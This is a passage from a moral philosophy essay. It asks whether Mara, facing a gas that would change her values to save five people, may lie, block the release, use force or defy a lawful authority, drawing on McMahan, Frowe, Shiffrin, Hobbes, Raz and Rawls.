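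In variant (c), Mara is liable to the change. McMahan thinks people who are liable to a harm usually may not prevent it, even by harmless means, because someone else would be harmed as a result. He allows an exception for a liable person who can distribute the harm more fairly than anyone else can. Mara might qualify if she could stop the threat to the five by making a guiltier partner breathe the gas in her place. Otherwise, she may not jam the valve, and it is doubtful that she may even run.

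### The murderer at the door

Mara could also save her commitments by telling the engineer that the gas has already been released. He would go home, and the five would die. She would not have hurt him or touched his equipment, so if only bodily harm could wrong him, lying would be no worse than jamming the valve.

Most philosophical discussion of defensive lies concerns lying to a murderer. In 1796 the French politician Benjamin Constant published a pamphlet criticising "a German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. According to Wood's (2012) introduction to *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, the editor of a German translation of the pamphlet reported that Constant had told him he meant Kant. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a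 right to a truth that harms others.

Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) that we owe truthfulness to everyone in any statement we can't avoid making. The University of Oslo's *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*, an announcement of a talk by Jens Timmermann, gives Kant's core argument that a right to lie would undermine contractual rights and be disastrous for human society. Cambridge University Press' *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) explains that the householder in Constant's story can't just keep quiet, because the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he answers yes or no.

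Constant's principle gives Mara little help. In his story, the truth would harm the friend and the lie would harm no innocent person. If Mara tells the truth, five other people will live and she will bear the burden. Her lie would harm others, or at least leave them to die. Kant would forbid her to lie, but he would also forbid the householder to lie, which few people accept. His view is especially odd if combined with the ordinary belief that we may use force to defend others, since the householder could then knock the murderer down but not mislead him.

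Seana Shiffrin takes a middle position in *Speech Matters* (2014). She thinks lying is wrong even when it deceives nobody, because people can't rationally rely on one another's word if speakers may say what they don't believe. But she recognises what she calls justified suspended contexts, in which there is good reason to suspend the presumption that a speaker is being truthful. One example is a host's polite remarks to a nervous guest. Another is the murderer's question. Scanlon (2017), reviewing the book, quotes her explanation that the presumption is suspended because the criminal aims to use the information to commit a crime.

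Under this narrow exception, the householder may say that his friend isn't there, but, as Simpson explains in a review of *Speech Matters*, he may not volunteer an elaborate story or pretend to help the murderer while secretly working against him. In a reply to critics, *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), Shiffrin adds that her argument doesn't depend on the murderer having lost a right to the truth. She doubts that anyone can lose a right to the truth about matters that bear on their moral redemption. She argues instead that the householder could not ethically give the murderer this information because doing so would make him complicit in the crime.

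Telling the engineer the truth would help him do something permissible, though Mara would lose a great deal by it, so she would not be complicit in a crime. It is hard to extend the exception to lies that avoid assisting an infringement of the speaker's own right, because Mara is free to waive her right, while the householder can't waive his friend's. Mara could ethically tell the engineer that the valve is still shut, so Shiffrin's reason for suspending the presumption is missing, and Shiffrin's account seems to rule out the lie.

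### Lying to someone who is in the right

The engineer has done nothing that would cost him his claim to truthfulness. If infringing Mara's right made him liable to a broken arm, it would presumably make him liable to a lie too. But if his justification preserves his right against injury, it should also preserve his claim to truthfulness. Mara therefore needs a reason for lying to him that is strong enough to outweigh that claim.

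Mara doesn't need such a reason to keep silent. Shiffrin thinks that people must control which of their thoughts they reveal, so refusing to speak is different from speaking falsely. Suppose the engineer misreads a gauge and thinks the gas has already gone out. If Mara corrects him, she will lose her commitments, and she has no duty to accept that loss to save the five. If she stays silent, she merely declines to volunteer, whereas if she tells him that the gauge is right, she creates or at least strengthens the mistake. The difference is smaller if he has said, "I'll assume it's gone out unless you tell me otherwise." Shiffrin accepts that silence can deceive, and she finds deception harder to judge than lying because it also depends on how the audience can be expected to interpret what a person says or leaves out.

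Jamming the valve takes away one of the engineer's options but doesn't affect his judgement. He knows that the gas hasn't been released, so he can look for a wrench, call another crew or drive out to the five himself. If Mara lies to him, he will think the five are safe and stop trying. The lie may therefore deprive them of a second chance that jamming the valve would have left them. It may also make his later choices worse. He will have to live with having gone home, and he may not believe the next resident who tells him that an alarm is false.

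Shiffrin worries mainly about trust of this kind. She argues that adversaries need to be able to rely on each other's word even during a conflict, or they can settle it only by force. Mara could need such trust herself. Suppose the five escape on their own just before the hour, and only she knows. She could keep her commitments by telling the engineer, but only if he has some reason to believe her. He would have very little reason to if everyone in her position were permitted to lie.

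Simpson objects that considerations like these give us only reasons against lying that an emergency can override. People can rebuild relations with those who have used violence against them, and it would be strange if they couldn't with someone who had lied to them. This seems right, but the five are in an emergency too. If the lives at stake decide when lying is permissible, they count against Mara's lie. Her case for lying, like her case for jamming, has to depend on a permission to put herself first.

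Mara would be defending her own mind by interfering with the engineer's, but her interference would be much smaller. The engineer would acquire one false belief about a valve, reason about it as usual and give it up when he learned the truth, whereas Mara would permanently lose what she cares about most, through a process that gave her no reasons. She can consistently object to the gas and still tell the lie, unless her objection is that nobody may ever change another person's mind without permission.

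Suppose Mara can save herself only by lying to the engineer or by breaking his arm. The five will die either way, so their lives count equally against both. But the two options treat the engineer differently, and most people would much rather hear a false report about a valve than have an arm broken. Mara's permission to put herself first could outweigh the five lives and a minor wrong to the engineer, but not the five lives and a serious injury. In that case she may lie to him but not injure him. McMahan does not discuss lies here, but if an owner who has no duty to give up his insulin may thwart the passer-by without seriously harming her, it seems he may tell her that the cupboard is empty.

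A lie can be worse than a use of force. If Mara falsely tells the engineer that a car has hit his daughter, he may suffer more than he would from a bruised shoulder. If she broadcasts a false all-clear on the town's emergency channel, people may ignore a true one later. And if she could jam the valve as easily as lie, she should jam it, because that doesn't violate the engineer's claim to truthfulness and gives the five a better chance.

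### Force

McMahan's restriction on the owner of the insulin applies to serious or substantial harm, so Mara might be allowed to hold the engineer's sleeve or push past him to reach the valve. On McMahan's view, she may not break the engineer's arm, even if nothing else would save her. Someone who thinks the engineer is liable can consider how likely each method is to work, because the necessity condition takes account of this. If he would probably see through a lie, the fact that lying is milder need not rule out injuring him, provided that injury is more likely to work.

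Injuring the engineer also changes what he may do to Mara. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda wrongfully attacks her. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but it will also prevent her from saving Billy. Valerie may, it seems, use more force against Amanda than she could to protect her finger alone, though it is hard to say how much more. If Mara wrongfully attacks the engineer, the five lives should likewise increase the force he may use to defend himself, even though deaths from a prevented rescue have lower weight.

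Killing him would mean six deaths for the sake of one person's commitments. Even if he were liable to some harm, a loss about as bad as losing a limb probably could not justify killing him.

The table applies the three views to Mara. The verdicts on jamming, injury and killing extend what these philosophers hold about threats to life, and the verdicts on lying are more speculative. "Left open" means that Quong's view, as described in the encyclopedia, gives no verdict, because it covers only cases in which the five are saved anyway.

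| What Mara does | Reasons against it | Liability view | Quong | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or protests in words | None, unless she urges him to neglect a duty | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves, and the five live (variant d) | None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Jams the valve, and the five die | The five lives | Allowed for Steinhoff, not for Hosein | Left open | Allowed, unless too many would die |
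| Lies, and the five die | The five lives; the engineer's claim to truthfulness | Same as jamming | Left open | Probably allowed where jamming is, if the lie does no serious harm |
| Blows the gas back once the five are safe | The engineer's right to mental integrity | Allowed | Probably allowed, since his loss would be about as great as hers | Uncertain |
| Breaks his arm, and the five die | The five lives; his right against injury | Allowed for Steinhoff, not for Hosein | Left open | Not allowed |
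| Kills him, and the five die | The five lives; his right to life | Doubtful even for Steinhoff, because she would survive the gas | Probably not allowed, for the same reason | Not allowed |

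## Frowe's argument that the victim must not resist

Steinhoff, Quong and McMahan each leave Mara some way of keeping her commitments at another person's expense, but Helen Frowe leaves her very little. Frowe holds that Workman, in Defensive Trolley, may not stop Engineer from turning the trolley, even by a method that hurts nobody, and may not kill Engineer to save himself once the five are safe. If the same applies to minds, Mara may not jam the valve, lie about it or blow the gas back into the engineer's cabin.

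Frowe's argument that the victim must not block the harm rests on a claim about rescuers. Most of the literature is about whether a bystander may turn the trolley, but Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, asks whether the bystander is required to. Her Requirement Thesis is that someone who has a lesser-evil justification for harming one person for the sake of others ordinarily has a duty to act on it.

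### The argument in steps

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, who reject the argument, set out the part about the rescuer in three premises and a conclusion.

1. You must minimise harm to others when you can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. By turning the trolley, Engineer would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights.
3. Engineer can turn the trolley without bearing an unreasonable cost.
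4. So Engineer must turn the trolley.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports how Frowe gets from there to the victim.

5. If morality requires Engineer to turn the trolley, it cannot also permit Workman to prevent this.
6. So Workman may not prevent it, even harmlessly.

Turning the trolley infringes Workman's right, but Frowe does not count this as a violation because she is writing for people who already think that saving the five justifies it. Anyone who accepts Thomson's later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley will reject the second premise.

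Once the five are safe, killing Engineer would no longer thwart their rescue, so the ban on killing her then has a different basis. Frowe thinks Engineer's justification protects her from liability, and killing one person to save another is not the lesser evil. So Workman has no justification for killing her, unless he may give his own life extra weight, as Quong believes.

The premise about minimising harm is more attractive than it may look. If the side track were empty, Engineer would clearly have to turn the trolley, since she could save five people just by pulling a lever. If Workman is on the track, his death is a strong reason against turning, but anyone who thinks turning is permissible has already weighed his death and judged that saving the five can justify it. Frowe regards this as a rescue like any other. Her critics have to explain why a rescuer who is entitled to act, and would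 lose little by acting, may let five people die.

### Objections to the duty to turn the trolley

One explanation is that Engineer would lose a great deal by becoming a killer. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer attribute this view to Walen and Wasserman (2012), who argue in *Agents, Impartiality, and the Priority of Claims over Duties* that Thomson gave too little weight to an agent's claim not to be required to act in ways he does not want to. This view has some merit, since people who have killed somebody by accident are often haunted by it for years. But we expect people to put up with a good deal of distress to save five lives, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer side with Frowe on this point. The objection would also be weaker in Mara's case because the engineer wouldn't be killing anyone, though he might find it hard to face her afterwards.

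Gordon-Solmon and Pummer instead attack the premise about minimising harm. Frowe concedes that the reasons for and against turning the trolley could be exactly balanced, in which case Engineer may do either. The premise as stated is therefore false, and they replace it with a weaker one, that you must minimise harm when the moral reasons to do so outweigh the moral reasons to refrain and the cost to you is reasonable. This change alone does little damage to Frowe's argument, because exact balance is rare and easily upset. If the reasons were exactly balanced with five people on the track, Engineer would have to turn the trolley if doing so would also save a sixth person's leg.

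Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's main proposal is that the reasons are usually only roughly balanced. Suppose two law firms offer you jobs that differ only in that one pays slightly more. The extra money makes that job the better choice. Now suppose you are torn between a career in law, which is lucrative and secure, and one in philosophy, which is more interesting and leaves you freer, and neither is better than the other. A slightly higher salary at the law firm probably wouldn't make law the better choice. If a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other, the two weren't exactly equal to begin with. They think that Engineer's choice resembles the choice between careers. The reasons to save five roughly balance the reason not to kill Workman, and so do the reasons to save six.

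The comparison doesn't fail just because law and philosophy offer different kinds of good while there are human lives on both tracks. The reason against turning the trolley is Workman's right, which carries more weight than the life it protects. Frowe gives no argument for exact balance, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that rough balance is at least as plausible. They haven't shown that the reasons in the trolley case are roughly balanced.

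In a note, they mention another way to resist Frowe's argument. The philosopher Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's power to require an act from its power to justify one. Five lives might have enough requiring force to oblige Engineer to act when the side track is empty, but not when acting would infringe Workman's right. The five lives could still have enough justifying force to permit her to act in that case.

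Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, develops three compatible accounts of why a rescuer may decline. One relies on parity, a form of rough balance, another on the rescuer's prerogatives, and the third on permissible moral mistakes, which are choices that go against what a person morally ought to do but are not wrong. Gordon-Solmon presents these as accounts of the rescuer's options, but they would have different consequences for Workman. If the reasons are on a par, they do not favour turning the trolley, so they do not require him to stand aside. But if leaving the trolley alone would be a mistake, even a permissible one, the reasons do favour turning it, and Workman would be preventing what Engineer had most reason to do.

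Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also argues that the premise about minimising harm is false, and adds Frances Kamm's argument that Engineer may leave the trolley alone. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, he and Seth Lazar defend a similar position on decisions under risk. They argue that an act that is permissible because it is the lesser evil is often permissible but not required. So the Requirement Thesis is a minority view, though that is little evidence either way about its truth, and Frowe's challenge about the empty track is still a good one.

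### When a permission becomes a duty

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suggest a simple model of how wide the rescuer's range of choice might be. Let N be the smallest number of lives that makes it permissible to infringe a given right. The rescuer has a duty to act only if more than M times N lives are at stake, where M is greater than one and set at 5 for illustration. If saving three lives can justify killing one person as a side effect, Engineer may choose whether to turn the trolley when doing so would save 3 to 15 people, and must turn it when doing so would save more than 15. For the right not to be killed as a means, N might be 100, which would give the rescuer a choice when 100 to 500 lives are at stake. The range is wider for the more stringent right because both ends are multiples of N.

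All of these numbers are assumed, as was the earlier upper limit of 18 for the trolley case, and M may differ from one right to another. The model is useful mainly because it separates when someone may infringe a right from when he must. Frowe's position is close to setting M at 1, so that a rescuer has a choice at exactly N lives and a duty above N.

Neither Frowe nor her critics apply any of this to minds. The table below extends the model to Mara, keeping M at 5. The values of N for the gas are invented. The value for the pill is the one reached earlier by assuming that two lives would justify the gas.

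| What the rescuer does | N | He may act or not | He must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills someone as a side effect | 3 | 3 to 15 lives | More than 15 |
| Kills someone as a means | 100 | 100 to 500 | More than 500 |
| Releases the gas, if Mara's right is weightier | 2 | 2 to 10 | More than 10 |
| Releases the gas, if Mara's right is less weighty | 1 | 1 to 5 | More than 5 |
| Gives Mara the pill to obtain her work | 67 | 67 to 335 | More than 335 |

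The weightier her right over her mind, the more lives must be at stake before the engineer has a duty to open the valve, and the wider the range of cases in which he has a choice. That range narrows when she has less to lose. If the gas took only her taste for opera, preventing a serious injury might justify opening the valve, and with five lives at stake the engineer would certainly have to open it. So if his duty removes her liberty to resist, that liberty is most limited when she has the least to lose, which seems right.

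We cannot determine from the model whether the engineer must open the valve to save the five. If M is 5, five lives create a duty only if N is less than one, so that saving someone from a harm less bad than death would justify the gas. That is possible if Mara's loss is about as bad as losing a limb, since it is plausibly permissible to destroy one person's leg, as a side effect, to save another from complete paralysis. If M is 3, five lives create a duty even when N is one. With a hundred people in danger, he almost certainly must open the valve, even according to Frowe's critics.

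The engineer's having a choice also doesn't mean that Mara may take it away from him. You may decide whether to give to a charity, but I may not intercept your cheque. Mara has a better case than I do. The engineer may keep the valve shut out of respect for her right, and it would be strange if he could rely on that right to let the five die while she could not. But the five lives still count against her resisting. Rough balance removes Frowe's reason for thinking that Mara must stand aside, but anyone who thinks she may resist still needs to give a reason.

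### From the engineer's duty to Mara's

If Engineer owes it to the five to turn the trolley, then in Hohfeld's terms the five have a claim against Engineer. That doesn't settle whether they also have a claim against Workman that he leave the switch alone. People sometimes have duties that others are free to frustrate. For example, a camp guard may have a duty to stop a prisoner of war from escaping, though the prisoner does no wrong by trying. Frowe could reply that the guard's duty comes from his job, and that the purpose of a job can require people to work against each other, whereas Engineer's duty is supposed to be what morality requires after taking everything into account, including Workman's death.

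In *Moral Combat*, Moore and Hurd (2020) use the term "mixed moral combat" for the situation that Frowe thinks impossible, in which one person has an obligation to do something and another has a permission to prevent it. Their example comes from an old puzzle about shipwrecked people and a plank that can hold only one of them. A mother might have an obligation to throw a man off the plank to save her child, while the man has a permission to stop her. Moore and Hurd object that moral combat would be unfair, but they don't say that it is contradictory. They imagine a malevolent Greek god who amuses himself by arranging morality so that one person can succeed in doing what is right only if another fails.

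This complaint works best where both people have obligations. If two mothers each have an obligation to put their own child on the plank, at least one of them must fail, however hard she tries. Mara has no obligation to resist. If she lets the gas come, the engineer will have done his duty and she will have done nothing wrong, so both can do everything they are morally required to do. If she jams the valve, she will keep him from doing his duty, and Moore and Hurd would count that as his failure, since they think we are obligated to do things, not merely to try. But most people would say that he no longer has a duty to open a valve he cannot open, and they would not think less of him.

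Frowe's own premise about minimising harm suggests a stronger objection. Under that premise, people are excused if they could prevent the harm only by making an unreasonable sacrifice. Engineer has no such excuse, because she sacrifices little by turning the trolley. Workman would bear nearly all the harm of the rescue, and almost nobody thinks that he would have to turn the trolley onto himself. If he is also excused from leaving the switch alone, then Engineer must turn the trolley and Workman need not let her. This is not paradoxical, because their duties differ with the sacrifices they would have to make, just as a strong swimmer may have to go in after a drowning child when a weak one need not.

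The weak swimmer, though, doesn't hold the strong one back. Frowe's premise is about when people must prevent harm. The duty not to obstruct someone else's rescue is probably harder to escape, and the duty not to kill bystanders is harder still. McMahan's case for harmless blocking relies on treating it as more like letting people die than like killing them. If that is correct, a large enough cost could excuse Mara for blocking the rescue. If it is wrong, she must leave the valve alone because of what she would be doing to the five. Either way, the engineer's duty does not by itself determine what she may do.

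### Standing aside and being used

I think the best answer Frowe could give starts from the fact that the weighing that justified turning the trolley already included Workman's death. If he may now weigh his death against the five lives again and decide that it outweighs them, his death must matter more when he is the one deciding, which would mean he is permitted to put himself first.

In *Help!* (2026), Frowe rejects the usual view that such permissions explain why people may refuse to rescue others. She argues instead that our duty to use ourselves as a means for other people's benefit is limited. She had already defended a "Limited Use View" of duties to save in a prize-winning paper, which is the starting point of her interview with Rhodes in *Self-Defense, Necessary Force, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*.

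Extending this principle to a victim who obstructs a rescue is an inference, but it gives Frowe a good reply to the argument from cost. Workman uses himself for the sake of the five if he turns the trolley onto himself, but nobody uses him if Engineer turns it, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. So the reason he need not volunteer does not permit him to obstruct, and the same is true of Mara and the gas.

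The pill in variant (a) differs from the gas because the rescuer needs ten years of Mara's work. Frowe connects our right not to save people with the wrongness of others forcing us to save them. If Mara doesn't owe the five that much work, giving her the pill looks like forcing her to save them, and she could resist it as she could any other wrong. Frowe's position may therefore forbid resisting the gas but permit resisting the pill.

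Suppose that Mara happened to park her car against the valve last week, and the engineer can't open it until she moves the car. If she moved it, she would be using herself and her property to save the five, and she would lose her commitments. So on this reading of Frowe, she may leave the car where it is, but she may not drive it there now. Her permission depends on when she parked. The difference between killing and letting die often depends on facts like this, and most people who believe in rights accept it, so the example doesn't refute Frowe's position. But it makes the position less comfortable, because some people will think that too much depends on the timing.

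One can also run her argument in reverse. If morality cannot both require Engineer to turn the trolley and permit Workman to prevent this, then anyone who is sure Workman may jam the switch should conclude that Engineer has no duty to turn the trolley. This response is reasonable when five lives are at stake but poor when a thousand are.

### Force against Mara, and after the rescue

If Frowe is right about blocking, Mara acts wrongly when she jams the valve, and this may make her liable to defensive harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014), calls it plausible that someone who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire is liable to such harm. Mara bears the five no malice, but she would knowingly and wrongly be cutting off their rescue. If responsibility is enough for liability, the engineer might be able to break her arm to reach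 the valve, and would not have to show that the five lives outweigh her injury as well as her commitments. On McMahan's view, she does no wrong by jamming the valve, so she keeps her full right against injury.

Once the five are safe, Mara may shut her windows. She may not use the fan to send the gas into the engineer's cabin, because he isn't liable and would lose as much as she would. But Frowe's reasoning rules this out only when his loss would be comparable to hers. If the gas would merely give him a headache, switching on the fan would be the lesser evil by a wide margin, and Mara could do it without special permission to put herself first. A passer-by could also do it for her, and by the Requirement Thesis he would ordinarily have to.

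## When a legitimate authority orders the change

In variant (b), a lawful authority gives Mara a fair hearing and then orders the engineer to release the gas. Many people think Workman may save himself from the trolley but a taxpayer may not barricade her house against the collector, even though a tax also takes something from her for other people's benefit. So an order from a legitimate authority seems to affect what a person may do to protect herself.

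How the body's authority affects Mara's freedom to resist depends on whether it has a liberty, a claim or a power. It may have only a liberty to interfere, so that it does no wrong by ordering the release but Mara remains as free to resist as she was before. It may also have a claim that she not obstruct the release, as a fire crew has a claim that nobody block the hydrant, whether or not the crew has told anyone to move. Or it may have what Hohfeld called a power, an ability to change people's duties by making a decision. For example, a judge who orders a debtor to pay by Friday gives him a duty he did not have before the order.

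Either a claim against obstruction or a power to make Mara submit would rule out jamming the valve. If the body has only the claim, she may still catch a train before anyone can give her the pill, and she may leave her car where she parked it last week. If it has the power, it can order her to stay in town and move the car.

### Hobbes on the condemned man

Thomas Hobbes defended nearly unlimited government, but he held in *Leviathan* that even a justly condemned man may disobey if the sovereign orders him to kill or maim himself, or not to resist his attackers. Schrock (1991), in *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan*, calls Hobbes the first political thinker to give guilty subjects a right to resist lawful punishment.

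Hobbes argued in the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed. He reasoned that people give up rights in order to gain some good for themselves, and nobody gains any good by letting himself be killed, so a man who seems to promise not to resist can't have understood his own words. Hobbes said the same about wounds, chains and prison, partly because a man seized by force can't tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. He thought everyone accepted this in practice, since armed guards lead criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law that condemns them.

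If nobody agrees to submit to punishment, it is unclear how the sovereign gets a right to inflict it. In *Of Punishments, and Rewards*, Hobbes traced this right to the one everyone had, before there was any government, to use whatever violence they thought necessary to preserve themselves. The subjects laid down their right to such violence and the sovereign kept his, so the right to punish was "not given, but left to him".

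Ristroph (2009), in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory*, reads Hobbes's right to punish and right to resist punishment as liberties that impose no duties on anyone. On her reading, breaking the law returns the criminal and the sovereign to a state of nature with each other, in which each may fight. She adds that they are not politically equal, because the other subjects have authorised the sovereign to punish on their behalf, while the criminal acts only for himself. Schrock doubts that a commonwealth can survive on these terms and, in a passage Ristroph quotes, concludes that Hobbes is left with no authority to punish and therefore no sovereign. Opposed liberties can logically coexist, but Schrock is right that a government with only a liberty to punish could never tell a condemned man that he ought to submit.

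Ristroph cites Deborah Baumgold's suggestion that Hobbes could safely allow the right to resist because it made no political difference, since the sovereign would nearly always win. This is less reassuring in Mara's case, since she needs to hold the valve shut for only a few minutes and five people will die if she succeeds. Hobbes also held that nobody may resist the sovereign to defend someone else, guilty or innocent, because that would take away the sovereign's means of protecting everybody. So Mara's sister could not guard the valve for her, whatever she might be permitted to do against an engineer acting on his own.

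### A promise not to resist the gas

Hobbes's main reason does not easily extend to a change that leaves Mara alive. Suppose the thousand people in a town agree that whenever gas threatens to kill five of them, the authority may divert it to a street with one resident, chosen by lot, where it will change that person's values. When the danger comes, each person has five chances in a thousand of being saved and one of being changed. Anyone who thinks the change is less than five times as bad as death gains from the agreement. Promising not to resist would then have an obvious point, whereas Hobbes thought a promise not to resist death could never have one.

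One could defend a promise not to resist execution in a similar way. Ristroph reports Claire Finkelstein's objection that a person might sometimes benefit from giving up the right to resist wounds or imprisonment. Ristroph replies for Hobbes that giving it up permanently would mean trusting someone else with one's survival, which she also finds irrational. But Mara isn't trusting anyone with her survival. Hobbes also argued that a man facing certain death will always prefer the risks of fighting. Some people would fight as hard for their convictions, but many would not, and Hobbes needed a motive strong enough for everyone.

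He also described the purpose of giving up rights in broader terms, as security in one's life and in the means of so preserving it "as not to be weary of it". Someone might argue that a life without one's deepest commitments is a life to be weary of. That argument would help a person whom a drug would leave listless, but not Mara, who will be content.

Susanne Sreedhar's *Hobbes on Resistance* (2010) suggests a broader reading. Martinich, in a critical review also titled *Hobbes on Resistance*, says she attributes to Hobbes the principle that people transfer only the rights they must transfer to achieve the purpose of their covenant. Mara could use this principle, since people can live in peace without letting the state dissolve anyone's conscience. Martinich thinks the rights to resist wounds and imprisonment are based on the need to stay alive. In the seventeenth century, wounds often became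 infected and prison often led to execution, as it did for Charles I. He also points out that, for Hobbes, subjects have given up the right to judge good and evil for themselves, which makes it awkward to use Hobbes to defend one's own moral commitments.

Martinich's reading seems closer to the text. On that reading, Mara may struggle if officers seize her, because she can't be sure what they will do next, but she has no Hobbesian liberty to stop a gas that she knows will spare her life.

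### Authority as a service

An authority with more than a liberty would give Mara a reason to stand aside. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that a person has legitimate authority over you, roughly, if you would conform better to the reasons that already apply to you by following his directives than by deciding for yourself. Raz restricts this to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Within those limits, the directive replaces your own weighing of the reasons. A patient who follows her pharmacist's instructions will usually get closer to the right dose than if she guessed, and she would lose that advantage if she reconsidered his advice each morning.

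Using the gas on Mara is not an exercise of authority over her in this sense, because it gives her no instruction to follow. The body directs the engineer, and the engineer changes her. Similarly, a drug that made reckless drivers keep to the speed limit might help them conform to reason more than any road sign does, but they would not be obeying anyone.

The test should also be applied to the reasons Mara has before the change, not the ones she will have afterwards. If some of her reasons depend on what she cares about, the gas will leave her with fewer of them, and she may then find it easier to do everything she has reason to do. That would not count as an improvement, just as a man isn't better at friendship because he has no friends to let down.

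The body can still direct Mara to keep away from the valve, and Raz's test applies to that order. If she doubts the facts, she should probably obey, because the body has gauges and engineers and she can only look through a window. If she accepts the facts but denies that saving five lives requires her to give up her commitments, the body's expertise will help less. On McMahan's view, she may jam the valve, so obeying would not help her do what morality requires. On Frowe's view, she must leave it alone anyway, and the order merely protects her from misjudging this. So Raz's account gives the body a good deal of authority over whether there is an emergency, but it can't give Mara a duty to make the sacrifice if she didn't already have one.

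His restriction about deciding for oneself helps Mara less than it might seem to. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but few people would say that the women must marry his choices. Choosing what to live for seems similar. But the body is telling Mara not to interfere with a rescue, rather than what to live for, and when other people's lives are at stake, getting it right matters more than deciding for oneself.

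### Just institutions and fair votes

Raz's account leaves out how the authority gained its position. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his test doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. A well-informed dictator might give Mara better directives than an elected council, but many people would still think only the council had a right to her obedience.

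Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, based the duty to obey on justice. He argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, whether or not they agreed to. The duty covers some unjust laws too, because no constitution can guarantee that the majority will be right, and people could not live together if each obeyed only the laws they approved of. This argument is much more promising for the body ordering the change than Raz's test. It could mean that Mara has a duty not to obstruct the change, which she would not have if an engineer were acting alone.

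But Rawls limited the duty. The burdens of injustice must fall fairly evenly over time and not be too heavy in any particular case, and nobody has to accept the loss of her basic liberties. One of these is liberty of conscience, which he thought the state may restrict only to protect public order and everyone's equal liberty. A constitution that let officials destroy a citizen's moral commitments to save five people would probably not be just by this standard. The body's defenders can reply that Rawls had persecution in mind, and nobody is persecuting Mara. The absence of persecution makes the order less insulting, but the order will still destroy her commitments.

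Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about justice, that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, and that the only way to treat people publicly as equals despite this is to give each an equal say. Someone who defies a democratic decision puts her own judgement above everyone else's. This argument applies uncomfortably well to Mara, who has about as much personal stake in the decision as anyone could. Christiano also thinks a democracy loses its authority when it denies some citizens their democratic or basic liberal rights, because it then no longer treats them as equals.

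Changing someone's values may exceed that limit in an unusual way. A majority of fifty-one in an assembly of a hundred would gain no votes by killing two opponents, but it would gain two by converting them. Citizens judge laws, officials and procedures by their values, so a government that could alter those values could manufacture approval of everything it did, including the alteration. People who lose a vote ordinarily have a reason to accept the result, because they can campaign against it and may win next time. Mara would still have the legal right to campaign after the gas, but she would no longer want to.

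Severity alone can't put the gas beyond a democracy's authority. Most people think a legitimate state may conscript soldiers for a just war, even though some of them will die, which is worse than what will happen to Mara. But conscripts share their risk with many others, and those who come home can vote against the government that sent them. The body could spread the risk in a similar way by choosing the street by lot, and it could confine the practice to emergencies in which the change happens to have no political use. Under such a rule, a fair procedure might well give Mara a duty not to jam the valve. The case for this duty would be weaker if officials picked her street themselves, and it would fail if they picked it because of what she believed.

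### Appeal, refusal and evasion

If the body does have authority, Mara could oppose its order in different ways. She might appeal, refuse openly and accept the penalty, or evade the order in secret.

An appeal opposes the order within the system that issued it. Even Hobbes allowed subjects to sue the sovereign over a demand based on an existing law, though not over one based on his power alone. Ristroph suggests that the rights of criminal defendants, such as the right to silence, are related to Hobbes's right to resist but are weaker, and that the state can tolerate and enforce them. Mara can appeal without violating any duty to submit, as long as the five can wait for the answer.

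Rawls called open refusal "conscientious refusal", which is disobeying a direct legal order for moral or religious reasons, with the authorities' knowledge. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag. Unlike civil disobedience, conscientious refusal need not appeal to beliefs that the majority shares. Civil disobedients show respect for the law by acting publicly and accepting the legal consequences, and a conscientious refuser can do the same.

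Accepting the penalty usually leaves a refuser with what he was defending. A pacifist who goes to prison instead of the army has not killed anybody and still believes that killing is wrong. Socrates, whom Ristroph describes drinking the hemlock without protest after refusing to escape, died with his convictions intact. If Mara refuses and then submits to the gas, she loses hers. She could keep them and still accept a penalty by jamming the valve, staying beside it and going to prison, but she would then have shown respect for the law while defeating the order. Refusing is also harder for her than for the pacifist. The army needs his cooperation, but the engineer can release the gas while Mara sits at home, so she has to obstruct the engineer if she wants to do more than protest.

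Rawls called secret non-compliance "conscientious evasion" and gave the example of covertly breaking a fugitive slave law. Accepting the penalty in that case could mean handing over the fugitive. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), defends a wider range of acts that she calls "uncivil disobedience", which may be covert, offensive or even forceful. She argues that the considerations people use to support a duty to obey the law, such as justice, fairness and the duty to help those in danger, can also require them to resist injustice.

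By this reasoning, secrecy isn't always worse than openness. If officers would drag Mara from the valve as soon as she announced herself, an open refusal would be only symbolic. But Delmas is writing about resistance to injustice, as Rawls was when he used the fugitive slave law as his example. Most defences of disobedience likewise assume that the law or order is unjust. If the order to release the gas is just, fairness and the duty to help people in danger count against Mara's refusal.

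Conscientious objection is a partial exception, since states sometimes excuse pacifists from wars the states believe are just. Hobbes thought a timid man could in many cases refuse to fight if he sent an adequate soldier in his place, but that nobody could refuse when defending the commonwealth needed everyone able to bear arms. These exemptions work because someone else can take the objector's place. The body ought to excuse Mara if the gas could go down another street where somebody had volunteered to take it, but if there is only one street, the comparison favours the body.

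### When the order may be a mistake

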